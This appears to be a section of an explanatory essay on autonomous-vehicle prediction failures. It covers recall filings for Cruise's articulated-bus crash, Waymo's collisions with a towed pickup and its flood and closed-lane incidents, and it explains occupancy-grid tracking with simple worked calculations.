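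### A bus that could bend

A system can correctly recognize something made of several parts and still predict its movement badly. On March 23, 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise drove into the back of an articulated bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint, in San Francisco.

Cruise recalled the software in 300 vehicles. US manufacturers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and for driverless cars a recall often means a software update. According to Cruise's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car detected both sections as the bus pulled out of a stop. When the bus moved into the car's lane, the rear section hid the front one. The bus then slowed down, but the car braked too late because the software inferred that the hidden front was still moving forward and that the rear would follow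 it.

Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* explains that the software had recognized that the bus could bend. The car hit the bus at about 10 mph, damaging a fender and injuring no one. Cruise updated its fleet within two days. It had found no other collision of this kind in over a million driverless miles, and its simulations suggested that the error needed an unusual combination of positions, speed and timing.

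A better label would not have prevented this crash. The software knew about the joint, which is exactly the kind of knowledge that a simple label such as "vehicle" leaves out, but it applied that knowledge in one direction only. If the joint bends by an angle $\phi$, the speeds of the two sections are related approximately by

$$v_{\text{rear}} = v_{\text{front}} \cos\phi$$

With a bend of 20 degrees, the rear moves at 94 percent of the front's speed, so seeing the rear section slow to a stop is strong evidence that the front is slowing too. Cruise's software instead predicted the motion of the rear, which its sensors could see, from an outdated estimate of the front.

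Cruise's software relied on a model of the whole bus and gave too little weight to a current measurement. The Tempe software made a related mistake by discarding what the sensors had measured and relying on a label.

### A pickup towed backwards

On December 11, 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards. The tow truck was driving straight ahead in a turn lane, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the next lane. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speeds, and nobody was injured.

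Waymo updated its fleet between December 20 and January 12 and then filed a recall covering 444 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the company says the problem was incorrectly predicting how the towed vehicle would move. The pickup's rearmost wheels were turned to one side, which kept it at a constant angle and out of line with the tow truck.

Waymo did not report how its software had labelled the pickup, so the collisions are not evidence of a classification error. The label "vehicle" would have been correct, but a vehicle normally travels in the direction it is facing, or straight back when it reverses, and the pickup did neither. Its wheels were on the road, but another vehicle determined where it went.

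A simple motion model shows how much difference this can make. Suppose that a system assumes that vehicles move along the line of their own bodies, and it sees one at 20 degrees to its actual direction of travel, moving at 10 meters per second. After two seconds, the prediction is off to one side by

$$10 \times 2 \times \sin 20^\circ \approx 6.8 \text{ meters}$$

which is almost two lanes. Waymo has not published the model its software used, and the real error may have been quite different.

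The second collision also shows a risk of using one program in many cars. When a human driver misjudges a strange object, the next driver may well judge it correctly. Every Waymo car with the same software was liable to make the same mistake, and Waymo had no time to update the software after the first collision. Waymo considered such a towing arrangement exceptionally rare, but once the first car had encountered one, a second error was likely.

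### Slowing down for a flood

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and continued at a reduced speed. Claims Journal (2026) reported that the flood swept the car into a creek. Waymo recalled the software in 3,791 vehicles.

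The filing again gives no internal labels, but it shows that the car detected the flooded lane. A flooded lane can lie on the border between a road and a body of water. This is a relative borderline case, because a depth gauge would settle whether a car could get through. The car had no depth measurement and took an action halfway between driving on and stopping.

Slowing down was the best action in the earlier example of a shape that might be a car or a pedestrian, because it prevented most of the possible collisions. It does much less for a car that enters deep water. Suppose that entering deep water has a loss of 1,000 at any speed, slowing down has a loss of 5 for the delay, and stopping has a loss of 50. If $q$ is the probability that the water is too deep, stopping is better when

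$$5 + 1{,}000\,q > 50$$

which means when $q$ is above 0.045. Slowing down still makes sense as a way to get a better look, provided that the car stops before the water's edge if it remains unsure.

On the day of the incident, Waymo changed its maps and added weather restrictions to keep its cars off faster roads where and when the risk of flooding was high. The filing describes these changes as an interim remedy and states that Waymo was still developing the final one.

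The interim remedy depended partly on knowing in advance where floods would be. On May 20, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove into a flooded street before the National Weather Service had issued any of the alerts the company monitors. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) describes footage of a car in water almost up to its headlights. Waymo resumed service in Atlanta after a week. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026), Waymo had to recover only one car there, and the storm temporarily delayed a handful of others.

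Stopping can also cause problems. During a storm in San Francisco on November 18, a Waymo car stopped in front of water spouting from the street. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the car blocked one of the few lanes other drivers could still use. A passenger elsewhere in the city said his car had pulled over about ten times in an hour and a half. Waymo then suspended service for the rest of the day. Seven months after San Antonio, the company was still dealing with severe floods partly by taking its cars off the road.

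A car that stops for a flood therefore also needs a safe place to wait or another route. Stopping short of the water would clearly have been better than driving in for the single car in San Antonio. But a fleet that stopped on every flooded street would block many lanes, and the loss of 50 in the example would then be too low.

### Tracking occupied space without labels

In Tempe, San Francisco and Phoenix, the cars hit solid objects whose movement they had predicted wrongly. Such predictions can depend less on labels if the car tracks which parts of its surroundings are occupied, and how fast those parts are moving, without first classifying what occupies them.

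Robotics researchers have used a version of this idea, the occupancy grid, since the 1980s. A modern system might work as follows.

1. The software divides the space around the car into small cells, for example 20 centimeters wide.
2. After each scan, it updates the probability that each cell is occupied.
3. It estimates a velocity for each occupied cell by matching successive scans, or from radar, which can measure directly how fast something is approaching.
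4. It moves the occupied cells forward in time and checks whether any of them will overlap with the car's planned path.

For the second step, if a new scan on its own gives a cell a probability $p$ of being occupied, the software can multiply the cell's odds by the odds from the scan:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

Starting from even odds, three independent scans that each give a probability of 0.7 produce odds of $(0.7/0.3)^3 \approx 12.7$, or a probability of 0.93. Fairly weak evidence from single scans soon adds up, without the software ever having to name the object. A bare grid needs a further adjustment for moving objects, because old evidence has to move with them.

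The simplest version of the fourth step assumes that everything keeps its current velocity $v$. If $O(x, t)$ is the probability that position $x$ is occupied at time $t$, then

$$O(x,\, t + \Delta) = O(x - v\Delta,\, t)$$

The Tempe crash illustrates what this could achieve. The NTSB's lane widths put the woman about 9.5 meters to the left of the point of impact when the radar first detected her, so she was walking at roughly 1.7 meters per second. By 4.2 seconds before impact, the lidar had followed her for one second. With the measurement error assumed earlier, a tracker could have predicted her position at impact to within about half a meter. The car was about 2 meters wide, so the tracker would have predicted a collision about two seconds before the last moment the car could have stopped within Uber's ordinary braking limits.

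This prediction does not depend on whether she was a pedestrian, a cyclist or something else. The person and the bicycle are a group of cells moving in the same direction at the same speed. A combination like this is no harder to follow than any other object, as long as its parts keep moving steadily.

The method would probably also have helped with the bus and the pickup. The cells of the bus's rear section were slowing down, whatever its hidden front was doing. The pickup's cells were moving with the tow truck, and the calculation doesn't depend on which way the pickup faced. The method also suits odd stationary objects, because they occupy space whatever their shape. In one of the Uber fleet's earlier incidents, a test car hit a bent bollard that leaned partly into its lane.

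Camera-based methods, such as the foreign-object detectors that Shoeb and colleagues compared, can supply part of the information. But these detectors work on single images, so a tracker would still have to add distance and velocity, and any object the detectors missed would also be missing from the tracker's grid.

### What occupied space leaves out

Predictions based on current velocity become less accurate the further ahead a system has to predict. If a cyclist speeds up at 1 meter per second squared, a constant-velocity prediction is wrong by $\tfrac{1}{2} t^2$ meters after $t$ seconds, which is half a meter after one second and 8 meters after four. Knowing the class helps narrow what might happen in those seconds, because a cyclist can speed up, turn or stop in ways that a bus can't.

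Class matters most for things that haven't started to move. A pedestrian waiting at the roadside and a mailbox both have zero velocity, so a tracker without classes will predict that both stay still. Uber's software made the same prediction for anything labelled "other". A pedestrian's posture can give some warning of movement, but software has to recognize a person before it can use that warning.

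Some things also occupy space without posing any danger. Steam from a manhole or a drifting plastic bag can fill cells in the car's path, and a car that brakes hard for each of them may cause rear-end collisions. Of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in Uber's test fleet, 25 were cases in which another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB did not report how many of these followed sudden braking. Uber had introduced its one-second delay to deal with false alarms, and a system that reacts to anything that occupies space needs a better way to deal with them.

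A sensible design therefore uses both kinds of prediction. Uber's repaired software did this by combining an object's past positions with the goals of its class. Another option is to use the class-free prediction to set a minimum level of caution, so that a label can make the car more careful about an object but cannot make it ignore a collision course its sensors have measured. The label "bicycle" could then warn that someone might swerve, but it could not make the car treat a woman walking across the road as if she were travelling along a traffic lane. The car would have more false alarms, because either prediction could make it brake.

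Neither prediction helps much when the danger isn't an object. A flooded lane may look like an empty, flat surface, and a tracker of occupied space could mark it as free. Waymo's most recent recalls include similar cases. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles twice in one day in November 2026. One recall was for cars that entered closed freeway lanes, and the other was for cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled them to.

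Waymo counted 11 closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 9, none of which caused a collision or an injury. It was still working on a fix at the end of the month and had taken its cars off freeways in the meantime. California authorities had already banned the cars from the state's freeways because they had repeatedly entered construction zones.

In one incident, police were driving slowly across a freeway to hold back traffic, and a Waymo car tried to overtake them on the shoulder. In terms of occupied space and velocity alone, the scene contained slow vehicles and an empty strip of pavement beside them. To respond correctly, the software had to recognize that these were police vehicles blocking the road on purpose.
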